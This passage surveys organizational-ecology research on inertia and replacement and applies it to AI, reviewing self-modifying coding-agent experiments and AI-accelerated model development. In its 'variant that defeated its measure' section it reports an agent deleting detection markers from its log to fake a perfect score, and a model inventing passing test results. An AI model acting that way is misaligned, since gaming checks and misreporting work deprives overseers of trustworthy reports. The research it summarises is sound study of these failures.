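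Researchers also differ on which features are core. Kelly and Amburgey list a change of structure among the core changes that did not raise the risk for voluntary organizations, while Singh and Lumsden give structure as an example of a peripheral feature. A prediction about core change is hard to refute if researchers can disagree afterwards about what was core.

Timing may explain part of the conflict. Kelly and Amburgey counted all the changes an airline had made up to that point, because they assumed that the harm from changes adds up. A change from twenty years ago counted as much as one from the previous month, so a brief rise in risk would have been hard to detect. Among 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years, a change raised the risk of failure immediately, and the effect then faded.

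That pattern makes sense if a change has two effects. Reorganizing takes people away from their usual work and forces them to learn new routines, which nearly always hurts performance at first. The new arrangement may then suit the market better or worse than the old one. An organization can therefore make the right change and still fail before it benefits. The same change might look harmful, harmless or beneficial, depending on when the researcher measures it.

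The airline study also found momentum, in that airlines that had made one kind of change were more likely to make the same kind again. The Finnish newspapers showed a similar pattern for a while after each change. Some organizations evidently get into the habit of changing in a particular direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their structures don't change.

Kelly and Amburgey expected deregulation to make core changes more common, but three of the four kinds became less common, or two after accounting for earlier changes. They count this against the theory. Yet the numbers of new airlines and of failures both jumped after 1978, although the failure rate did not rise. Many new firms entered while existing firms changed less than before, which looks quite like what Hannan and Freeman had described in 1977.

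### Age and size

If reliability comes with practice, young organizations should fail more often than old ones. Organizational ecologists call this the liability of newness. New organizations have to teach people unfamiliar roles and win customers from competitors those customers already know. Singh and Lumsden judge that most of the evidence supports the idea, but they also give another explanation for the pattern. Suppose half of new firms are sound and half are badly conceived. The bad ones close early, so the firms still open after ten years are mostly sound, and the failure rate falls with age even if no firm has learned anything. Hannan allowed for such hidden differences in a later analysis and still found that failure declined with age, so they are probably not the whole explanation. Among the airlines, however, age had no significant effect on failure.

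The evidence on size is stronger. Small organizations fail more often in nearly all the studies that Singh and Lumsden review, and larger airlines were less likely to fail in Kelly and Amburgey's data. Researchers say this is because small firms have more trouble raising capital, are burdened more by regulation and can't offer employees the same long-term security. These reasons have little to do with reproducible structures, so the finding fits the theory but gives it little support.

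It is less clear whether organizations become more rigid with age. The first results for voluntary social service organizations in Toronto suggested that every kind of change became more common over time. Once the researchers accounted for the time since the last change, they found that core changes became rarer with age and peripheral ones more common. Older health maintenance organizations took longer than younger ones to convert to for-profit status after a radical shift in their environment. But older semiconductor companies had drifted further from their original strategy than younger ones, and day-care centres had two peaks of strategic change, one in adolescence and one much later. Singh and Lumsden reasonably conclude that the distinction between core and periphery is useful but that too few studies have tested it.

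### How adaptation and selection depend on each other

Geroski (2000), in *Exploring the Niche Overlaps Between Organizational Ecology and Industrial Economics*, observes that economists usually start from the opposite assumption, that firms can change fairly easily. They call the obstacles to change "adjustment costs" and tend to think of them as temporary, but regard the barriers that keep new firms out of a market as lasting. Economists therefore expect existing firms to do much of the adjusting, whereas ecologists expect newcomers to do it.

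Geroski thinks organizational ecologists have gone too far. Organizations do change, and mergers, which the ecologists' theory can barely account for, can transform a whole market. Managers also look ahead. The birth rate of ants falls when their patch of forest floor gets too crowded, but a manager who expects new competitors can act before any arrive. Geroski also wants economists to take seriously the possibility that firms can't easily change. Unlike a newcomer, a profitable firm has a reason to hold back a new product that would take sales from its old one.

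*Organizational Adaptation and Environmental Selection*, a 1991 paper by Levinthal, calls adaptation and selection "interrelated processes of change" in its subtitle. Both sides tend to treat them as rivals, so that more of one must mean less of the other. But selection works only if differences between firms last, which requires some inertia. If every firm could copy the best one overnight, the best would not keep its advantage long enough to grow at the others' expense. Adaptation, in turn, produces some of those differences.

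Geroski argues that high barriers to entry protect existing firms from replacement and also remove much of the pressure on them to improve. Markets with lower barriers may therefore have more of both replacement and adaptation. The balance between the two probably shifts as a market ages. Early on, firms are small, entry is easy and nobody knows what customers will want, so everyone experiments. Once a mass market develops, firms invest in large plants, distribution networks and brands. Those investments make it harder for the firms to change course and more expensive for others to enter.

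### Dividing a gain in productivity

Survival is a crude measure of success, as Geroski also complains, because a firm that has grown tenfold counts the same as one that has barely stayed open. Economists can instead measure how much of an industry's productivity growth (growth in output for a given amount of labour and capital) came from firms improving, from business moving to more productive firms, and from new firms replacing those that closed. The calculation is related to the Price equation, with extra terms for entry and exit.

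The answer depends on choices that may seem technical. Suppose one factory makes a fifth of an industry's output with a productivity of 80, and the rest have a productivity of 100. The weak factory closes, and a new one takes over its share. The new factory's productivity starts at 90 and reaches 110 after ten years, while the others rise to 105. The industry's average productivity rises from 96 to 106.

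| Source of the 10-point gain | Comparing only the first and last years | Adding up yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the weak factory | 0.2 × (110 − 80) = 6 | 0.2 × (90 − 80) = 2 |
| Improvement within factories | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 |

Replacement accounts for 60% of the gain in one column and 20% in the other, although both describe the same industry. Comparing only the endpoints counts the new factory's ten years of learning as part of the replacement, while comparing every year counts it as improvement within a factory. The choice of unit also matters. If one company owned both factories, a study of companies would record no replacement. Economists who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether growth comes mostly from replacement.

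The timing of measurements would also matter for AI models. If a new model replaces an old one and then improves through further training, an analyst who measures only before the replacement and after the training would count the later improvement as part of the replacement. An analyst who also measures in between would count it as a gain within the model.

### The missing mechanism of inheritance

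Organizational ecology borrows from Darwin, but philosophers of science have objected that it leaves out an essential element, inheritance. In biology, successful organisms have offspring that resemble them. Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, agrees that organizational ecology does not explain how successful solutions pass from one organization to the next, and notes that Hannan and Freeman admitted this in 1989.

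This gap limits what the theory can explain. If the worst of ten firms closes, the average performance of those left is higher, and it rises again when the next worst closes. But closures alone cannot produce a firm better than the best of the original ten. Improvement accumulates only if new firms adopt what worked in earlier ones and add to it.

Dollimore's proposed repair uses a distinction from the philosopher David Hull. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact when it is copied. An interactor deals with its environment as a single unit, in a way that affects which replicators get copied. In biology these are roughly genes and organisms. Dollimore suggests that in business the replicators are routines, such as a way of scheduling flights, and the interactors are firms. On this view, a successful firm's routines spread, and learning within firms becomes part of the evolutionary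 account.

Reydon and Scholz (2014), in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, accept that routines might be replicators but argue that firms are the wrong sort of interactor. Successful firms do not "breed true" because they do not breed at all. Any firm may copy a routine, and there is no reason to expect it to spread mainly to firms of the same kind. Reydon and Scholz also object to how organizational ecologists define a population. Ecologists define it by a shared form, so an organization that develops a truly new form is no longer part of the population. A biological population is a community connected by descent, so its members can change without limit and still belong to it.

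These objections weaken the ecologists' claim to have a Darwinian theory more than they weaken the data. Counting how many airlines opened and closed after 1978 doesn't require a theory of inheritance. Explaining why the newcomers were any better than the firms they replaced does, and the ecologists have little to offer on this.

### From firms to AI models

AI developers are organizations, so the research applies to them, though no more firmly than to other organizations. It doesn't necessarily apply to their models, because a developer can persist while it replaces its models. A company too rigid to change its goals or strategy could still replace its models every few months, and might even be good at it because it had a fixed routine for doing so.

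Hannan and Freeman needed a long argument in 1984 to explain why organizations that resist change might come to dominate. A frozen model is inert and reproducible simply because its developer has stopped training it. Part of the developer's motive resembles the first premise of the 1984 argument, since customers and testers want tomorrow's model to behave like today's. But politics plays no part in a model's inertia, which ends as soon as the developer decides to train the model further.

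Most of the objection about inheritance doesn't apply to AI models, because they can be copied exactly. A copy has the same weights as the original, and a model fine-tuned from it usually keeps most of its abilities, so models pass on their traits in a way that firms do not. A lineage of models is also connected by descent, as Reydon and Scholz require of a population, whereas a market category such as "coding assistants" is only a set of similar products. But models also differ from organisms, because developers can deliberately combine what they learned from several predecessors or redesign a successor so thoroughly that it takes little from any of them. Inheritance between models is therefore possible but not guaranteed, and has to be checked case by case.

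Change also carries different risks for firms and AI developers. A firm has to keep serving its customers while it reorganizes, and it can't run the old and new organizations side by side for a month before choosing one, as a developer can with two models. When a developer replaces a model, most of the disruption that the ecologists worried about happens before release, when a failure wastes computing time but doesn't interrupt the service. Some of the disruption still reaches users, whose instructions and tools may suit the old model better. A system on the persistence route is more like a firm, because it changes while people depend on it. If an update damages something it used to do well, its users find out during their work. A saved checkpoint reduces this danger considerably by letting the developer restore the earlier version, whereas a firm can't return its staff, customers and suppliers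 to the state they were in before a failed reorganization.

Findings about the age of firms transfer poorly to AI models. Firms may become more reliable as they get older because their people learn, but a frozen model doesn't improve with time in service. If older models turned out to be less likely to be retired, it would probably be because the poor ones were already gone. As Singh and Lumsden caution about old firms, the survivors would be a filtered sample, so their qualities would be little evidence of how time affects a model.

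Retiring an AI model is also less final than the failure of an airline, which Kelly and Amburgey could treat as the end of the airline's history. A developer that keeps a retired model's weights can bring it back. Counting retirements would therefore overstate how much has been lost, and counting the models in use at any one time would understate the variety available for later development.

Geroski's point about competition carries over best to AI because it doesn't depend on how firms or models reproduce. A developer with no serious rival would have less reason to replace its model and less reason to build one that keeps learning. In that case, slow replacement wouldn't be evidence that models were improving in some other way.

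According to a later theorem about inertia, which may also be relevant, selection favours inert organizations more strongly when people are less able to foresee the consequences of a change, as happens when an organization is complex and hard to see into. Neural networks are also complex and hard to see into, so when a developer can't predict what an update will do to a running system, it makes sense to leave that system alone, build the changed version separately and compare the two. This case weakens as developers get better at predicting the effects of updates, or as testing becomes easy enough for a system to try out many changes to itself before adopting one.

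## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and compete with their variants

Since 2025, several groups have tested coding agents that edit their own source code by rerunning them with one part removed. Nobody can rerun the history of the airline industry without its newcomers. Some of these systems keep many versions and choose among them, while others keep one version and change it, so the results come closer to a controlled comparison of the two routes than the records of firms do. In all of them, the language model stays frozen and the agent edits only its scaffold.

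### From proof to testing

Programs that rewrite themselves are older than language models. In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO generated, changed and tested its own problem-solving rules. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, its success depended heavily on a user who removed bad rules by hand.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would need no such user. According to Wang, Piękos and colleagues in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), the machine continually searches for a formal proof that a change to its own code would raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it can expect to do from then on. When it finds a proof, it makes the change permanently. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the change may even affect the part that searches for proofs. The machine runs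 only once, so it can't try a change and start again, and it has to account for the time the search takes.

This is the purest form of improving one lasting system. The system keeps running and chooses its own changes, and the only safeguard against a harmful change is the requirement for a valid proof.

Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Even this seemingly obvious improvement may suit one setup and confuse the agent in another, and the only way to find out is to try it.

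In the 1990s, Schmidhuber had already built systems that tested changes to themselves by trial instead of requiring proof that the changes would help. Under his success-story algorithm, a system changed its own behaviour and periodically undid any changes that had not led to a higher rate of reward. Language models that can write code made this idea practical for whole programs. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presented SICA, an agent that edits its own code to improve its benchmark scores, speed and cost.

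### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. In the main experiment this first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, which could only overwrite a whole file at a time. Each round has four steps:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
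2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a further 140.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

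The rule in the first step is simple enough to write down. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks. Weak agents therefore seldom reproduce at first, but they do so more often as the strong agents have more children and their weights fall.

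After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents.

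Some of these improvements also helped other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only a little over one point with either of two other models.

Judged by the three questions, this is replacement in small steps. Nearly all of the parent's code carries over, the parent stays in the archive unchanged, and a program outside the agents selects which ones reproduce. Unlike in ordinary product development, each agent writes its own successor. The frozen model, the outer program and the growing archive persist throughout.

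### Removing the archive or the self-modification

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed or changed.

| Run | Who edits the agent | Which agent becomes the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | The parent itself | Any in the archive, by the weighted rule | 50.0% | 38.0% |
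| No self-modification | Always the first agent | Any in the archive, by the weighted rule | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The parent itself | Always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy | The parent itself | Always the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive lowered the score by 27 points on SWE-bench and 24 on Polyglot, while removing self-modification lowered it by 11 and 10. This seems to be strong evidence for replacement, because the run without an archive was a single system that kept accumulating changes to itself, and it made no progress on Polyglot.

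The run without an archive had a second handicap, however, because it accepted every edit that left the agent working, even one that lowered its score, and couldn't return to an earlier version. A sensible engineer maintaining one lasting system would save checkpoints and undo harmful edits. The greedy run, which Zhang and colleagues designed to imitate SICA, is much closer to that. It always builds on the best version so far, so a bad edit wastes only one attempt. It beat the run without an archive by 16.7 points on SWE-bench and 16 on Polyglot. The full system, which also builds on weaker agents, beat the greedy run by a further 10.3 and 8 points.

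Most of the loss in the run without an archive therefore probably came from having no test and no way to return to an earlier version, both of which a lasting system could have. The rest came from giving up other lines of descent, which are a real advantage of keeping several versions.

The table also lacks a run with neither an archive nor self-modification, in which the first agent would repeatedly edit the latest version. Without that run, one can't tell whether self-modification helps without an archive or only when an archive allows recovery from failed edits. About 51% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the run without an archive and 32.5% in the run without self-modification, so each part seems to make the other more useful.

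The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviation for the reduced versions. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as the runs without an archive or without self-modification. Some of the extra cost arose because the full system produced stronger agents, which take more tests and tend to cost more to run.

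Choosing the best of many agents by their scores on a small test also favors agents that got lucky. The winning agent scored 38.0% on the small test but 30.7% on the whole Polyglot benchmark, while the first agent scored almost the same on both. Luck could explain a few points of difference between the runs, but it is unlikely to explain 27.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each agent's score predicted the best score among its descendants in finished runs. The correlation was positive but fairly weak, and some agents with modest scores had better descendants than some high-scoring agents did.

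The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the number of tasks the clade's members have passed divided by the number they have attempted. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A passes 30 and its two children pass 20 each, while agent B passes 24 and its children pass 33 and 36. A scores higher than B individually, but A's clade has passed 70 of 180 tasks (39%) and B's has passed 93 of 180 (52%), so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B.

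For each clade, the system draws a random value from the range of success rates that the results so far make plausible. It then picks the agent whose clade has the highest draw, rather than the highest average. An agent with few results has a wide range, so it still gets a chance. The system also assigns tests one task at a time, so it can stop testing a poor agent early, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine puts each new agent through a whole batch of tasks even if it fails the first nine.

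Wang and colleagues compared three systems that started from the same agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 20.3% of Polyglot tasks. Each system could run 800 task evaluations.

| System | Correlation with best descendant, SWE-bench | Same, Polyglot | Final score, SWE-bench | Final score, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin | 0.29 | 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
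| Huxley | 0.78 | 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

These correlations give more weight to predictions based on more test results. With equal weights, the Huxley system's lead on SWE-bench shrinks, with correlations of 0.51 for Huxley, 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for Darwin. A clade also has more test results than a single agent, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. The Huxley and Darwin systems' final SWE-bench scores differ by two tasks out of 60.

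The reduction in processor time is more convincing. The Huxley system used 517 hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin system, and 347 hours on Polyglot, compared with 2,385, partly because Huxley edits and tests agents in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Huxley raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's prospects could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that every change uses exactly one unit of it. The original problem was so hard because the system had only a single lifetime. The first two assumptions remove that limit, so the result applies to agents in a laboratory and not to a system that has to do its job while it changes.

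When developers replace models, the best model to use may not be the best one to build on. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring model of each generation could easily discard one whose descendants would have done better.

### Learning from other lines of descent

Both of these systems use the archive mainly to choose parents. When an agent edits itself, it typically looks at one failure of its own. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. In the first, the agent compares its attempts at two different tasks to look for a common weakness. In the second, it looks at how an agent from another lineage handled the same task and adapts whatever worked to its own code.

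The comparisons narrow down the possible causes of a failure. If an agent fails a task that requires six abilities, any of the six could be at fault. If it also fails a second task that shares only two of those abilities, and the same fault caused both failures, the fault must lie in one of those two. A successful attempt by another agent also narrows the search by showing which differences between the two agents might matter.

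Liu and colleagues gave the Huxley and Mendel systems the same starting agent, the same small open model and the same budget of 200 task evaluations. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 68.3%, the best Huxley agent 73.3% and the best Mendel agent 78.3%. On Polyglot, the scores were 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2%, in the same order. The agents that had evolved on Polyglot then attempted tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, without further changes. The Huxley agent solved 13.3%, slightly less than the starting agent's 16.7%, and the Mendel agent solved 26.7%.

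Removing the comparison between tasks lowered the Polyglot score from 93.2% to 79.7%, and removing the comparison between lines lowered it to 74.6%. The second result matters for the choice between replacing models and improving one lasting system, because a single system can compare its own failures but has no other line of descent to learn from unless someone keeps one. The 74.6% score is also slightly below the Huxley system's 77.9%, so comparing tasks may achieve little by itself, or scores may vary by several points between runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs.

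### A single line of descent without scores

A later experiment weakens the case for the archive. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, which keeps only one current agent and uses no benchmark results while it evolves. In each round, the agent proposes seven improvements and builds each into a separate copy of itself. The language model then reads the seven modified programs, identifies which changes are compatible and writes them into one successor. The successor replaces the current agent if it passes fixed checks that it runs properly, which include a trial of its main functions but no benchmark coding problems.

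ELITE mostly follows the persistence route as defined here, because a single agent accumulates the changes, while its temporary copies supply ideas and never compete to be kept. But the parent remains until its successor has passed the checks, which the agent does not control.

Ren and colleagues ran all three systems from the same starting agent with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin and Huxley systems used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their evolution. The scores are averages over three runs.

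| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| Huxley | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

ELITE scored close to the others on the tasks that had guided them, and beat them on the two benchmarks that had not. Agents selected for their scores on one test had apparently become good at that test specifically. Similarly, when a variant of ELITE kept the best scorer of the seven copies instead of combining them, its Pro score rose to 91.7%, but it scored lower than the normal version on the other two benchmarks. Selection can greatly raise the score it is based on while improving little else, but the gains aren't always so narrow. In 2025, the Darwin system's agent, selected on SWE-bench, doubled the starting score on Polyglot.

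Ren and colleagues also tried ELITE with one proposed change per round instead of seven, so a single agent edited itself with no alternatives to compare. It reached 81.7% on Pro. The similar run of the Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive had gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. The newer language model is probably an important reason for the difference, since an archive matters less when the model rarely writes a disastrous edit. The checks were still essential, because without them ELITE ended at 59.4% on Pro and well below the starting agent on both other benchmarks. In a run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, one of the first seven copies scored 3.3%.

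Most of the progress in that run came from the first successor, which raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more accepted updates added only 5 points in total, with two setbacks along the way. Much of the gain may therefore have come from repairing a deliberately basic starting agent rather than from a long process of self-improvement. Another run started with an established agent and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and its score rose more steadily, from 71.7% to 83.3% over six accepted updates.

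These results are less decisive than they look from the averages, because most of ELITE's variants had only one run each. But they show that a lasting system can improve a great deal without competition among scored variants, as long as something reliable stops it from breaking itself.

### The variant that defeated its measure

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as text without running the command. In one case it invented a report that six software tests had passed. The report stayed in the agent's context, so the agent went on as if its code worked.

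To detect this, the researchers had the software add markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. An agent could score one point for avoiding imitation and another for using tools in every call to the model. The researchers hid the detection code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

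Over 150 rounds, the system produced two high scorers. Agent 96 scored 1.67 through legitimate fixes, such as filtering out invented results. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, the second of which removed the markers from the log, so the detector could no longer find any imitation, but the fault remained. Like Composer's deliberate invalid commands, this satisfied the measure without doing what its designers wanted. Zhang and colleagues found that such workarounds were more common when the agents could see the detection code.

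Sakana AI helped develop the system, and its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, credits the recorded family tree with making the problem easy to catch. Every agent in the archive has a known parent and a list of the lines it changed. Finding out how agent 114 had reached a perfect score required reading only two sets of changes. The honest alternative was also still in the archive, so work could continue without repairing agent 114.

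The record helped only because people read it. Selection by score alone would have favored the agent that cheated. A single lasting system could keep the same kind of record by saving every edit, so the advantage comes more from good records and small changes than from replacement. The advantage would be much smaller if the agents had changed a network's weights, because a reader can't tell from a list of altered numbers what the change was for.

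### Opening the improvement procedure to change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can rewrite its tools and way of working, but not the procedure that reads its failures and suggests improvements. That limit matters less in coding, because an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at editing itself, which wouldn't be true of an agent that got better at writing poetry.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program, and lets the agent edit both. On Polyglot, this system gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had tailored it to coding. It also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for training robots, where the Darwin Gödel Machine did poorly unless people adapted it by hand. Versions without self-improvement or without an archive made little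 or no progress.

The agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. Agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots were still good at producing better graders when the researchers moved them to grading mathematical proofs. Nearly all of that benefit came from the part of the program that makes improvements, rather than the part that had solved the earlier tasks. Skill at making improvements can therefore transfer from one kind of task to another. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

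The frozen model is one limit on all these systems. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let a model rewrite its own scaffold for a set of text-based games. Its score rose by 39.3 points on one game of moderate difficulty and by 33.0 on another, but not at all on the hardest, where the model was too weak and the game gave it too little feedback to learn from. Zhou also cites evidence that evolving a scaffold sometimes does no better than giving the original agent more compute at test time. Because the model's weights stay fixed, these experiments are better evidence about improving scaffolds than about whether a model that keeps changing its own weights would beat a series of new ones.

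The tasks are also unusually easy to score, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, and researchers can run the same tests on every variant. Much of the work people want from AI has no such test, and a slow or unreliable score would make it harder to select the better variants and to decide when to undo a bad edit. ELITE evolves without scores, but the researchers still needed them to find out whether it had improved. Zhang and colleagues also warn that misalignment could grow from one generation to the next if the benchmark leaves out safety.

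The rules for choosing parents stayed fixed in the original Darwin Gödel Machine and in the main experiments with hyperagents. Zhang and colleagues left them fixed to save computing power and see no obstacle in principle to letting agents edit them, which the hyperagent researchers have begun to try. These systems count as replacement largely because an outside rule decides which agents reproduce. Letting agents rewrite that rule would speed up the search, but it would also give them a say in which of them had successors, even though the archive would still hold their predecessors.

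## Whether one lasting learner would outpace a succession of models

The self-rewriting coding agents changed only the software around a frozen model. In the most capable systems, the weights change too, but only when the company replaces the model. A system that kept learning in use would have to improve faster than these successive models to overtake them.

### How fast frontier models are improving

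The current model now does much of the work on the next one. Anthropic, a leading developer whose models are called Claude, published internal figures on this in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, spring 2026 |
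| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Average speedup of code that trains a small model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| Claude's next research step judged better than the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

Several of these measures favor the models. Lines of code measure volume, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Claude judged whether the open-ended tasks had succeeded. The speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, though a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast. The last row covers 129 cases in which a researcher had taken a detour, which made the human choice easier to beat. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice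 only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic also describes a safety research project, run by its agents with little help, on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

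People still set the goals and decide which results to trust, which limits the overall gain. If writing code takes up 80% of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes only 3.3 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

Outside tests also show rapid progress. By METR's measure of task length, the best Claude model could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, 90 minutes a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI models can handle has recently doubled roughly every four months. To keep up, a lasting learner would have to handle tasks about 4% longer each week.

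All of this is replacement, much as Drexler pictured it, and it would still be replacement if people no longer took part in the work. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees an over 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The old model would still exist when the new one was ready, though people might have much less say in whether to switch.

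### The missing comparison

As of late November 2026, no company appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change through everyday use, so there is no lasting learner at the frontier to compare with this record. Products accumulate logs and notes, but according to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a deployed system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

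Experts disagree about how much AI models' inability to keep learning holds them back. Transformer reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called it a major bottleneck that would take more than a few years to remove, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With a month of that year left, no public frontier model kept learning by updating its weights, although Douglas might also count a good enough memory as a solution.

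The speed of replacement is well documented, but claims about how fast a lasting learner would improve rest on argument, much of which begins with the human species.

### What human history suggests

Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. An AI that kept learning might likewise become far more capable without a better design.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that human capability leapt because culture let people pass on some of what they learned, and that AI development doesn't share this cause. Other animals learn throughout their lives but pass on almost nothing except their genes. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second. It then makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what each generation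 learns, it advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as the genes do.

AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than training millions of small ones, deleting them and slightly adjusting the design. They often start the next large model from scratch, but each new model uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier work would save little. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest. Pope still thinks AI could speed up greatly, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data, but he doesn't expect a sudden jump from tapping a huge hidden reserve.

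Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied in 2025 that this account leaves out most of what made culture powerful. In Byrnes's view, open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would learn more mathematics without being given any new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense even without a computer to check their proofs. An AI that could do all three in any subject would keep moving further beyond what people had taught it.

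Current systems clearly generate ideas, and they can select among them where an outside test exists, as the coding agents did with their benchmarks. Those agents had all three of Byrnes's ingredients in a small domain, and their scores rose by tens of points without runaway improvement. That is only weak evidence against Byrnes, because the underlying model was frozen and the agents depended on a test written by someone else. Anthropic's comparison of research steps comes closer to testing the judgement Byrnes has in mind. The models were improving at it, but they rarely beat a researcher who was already pursuing a good approach.

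Pope's argument is weakest on accumulation, because the bottleneck that held animals back is absent from training but still affects everyday use. A frozen model may work out something useful in a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia. Developers can recover some of these lessons by training the next model on records of use, but that takes months and captures only what the records contain and the developers choose to keep. If millions of copies of a model could keep and share what they learned in use, the gain might be large, though there is no good estimate of its size.

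Even if AI acquires all three ingredients, the change might not be sudden. Byrnes expects it to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years. Human history gives little idea of how fast a machine would go, because it is only one case and unfolded over thousands of generations. Some discoveries also have to wait for experiments. Byrnes rightly points out that some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, so good judgement can replace some experiments, but not all.

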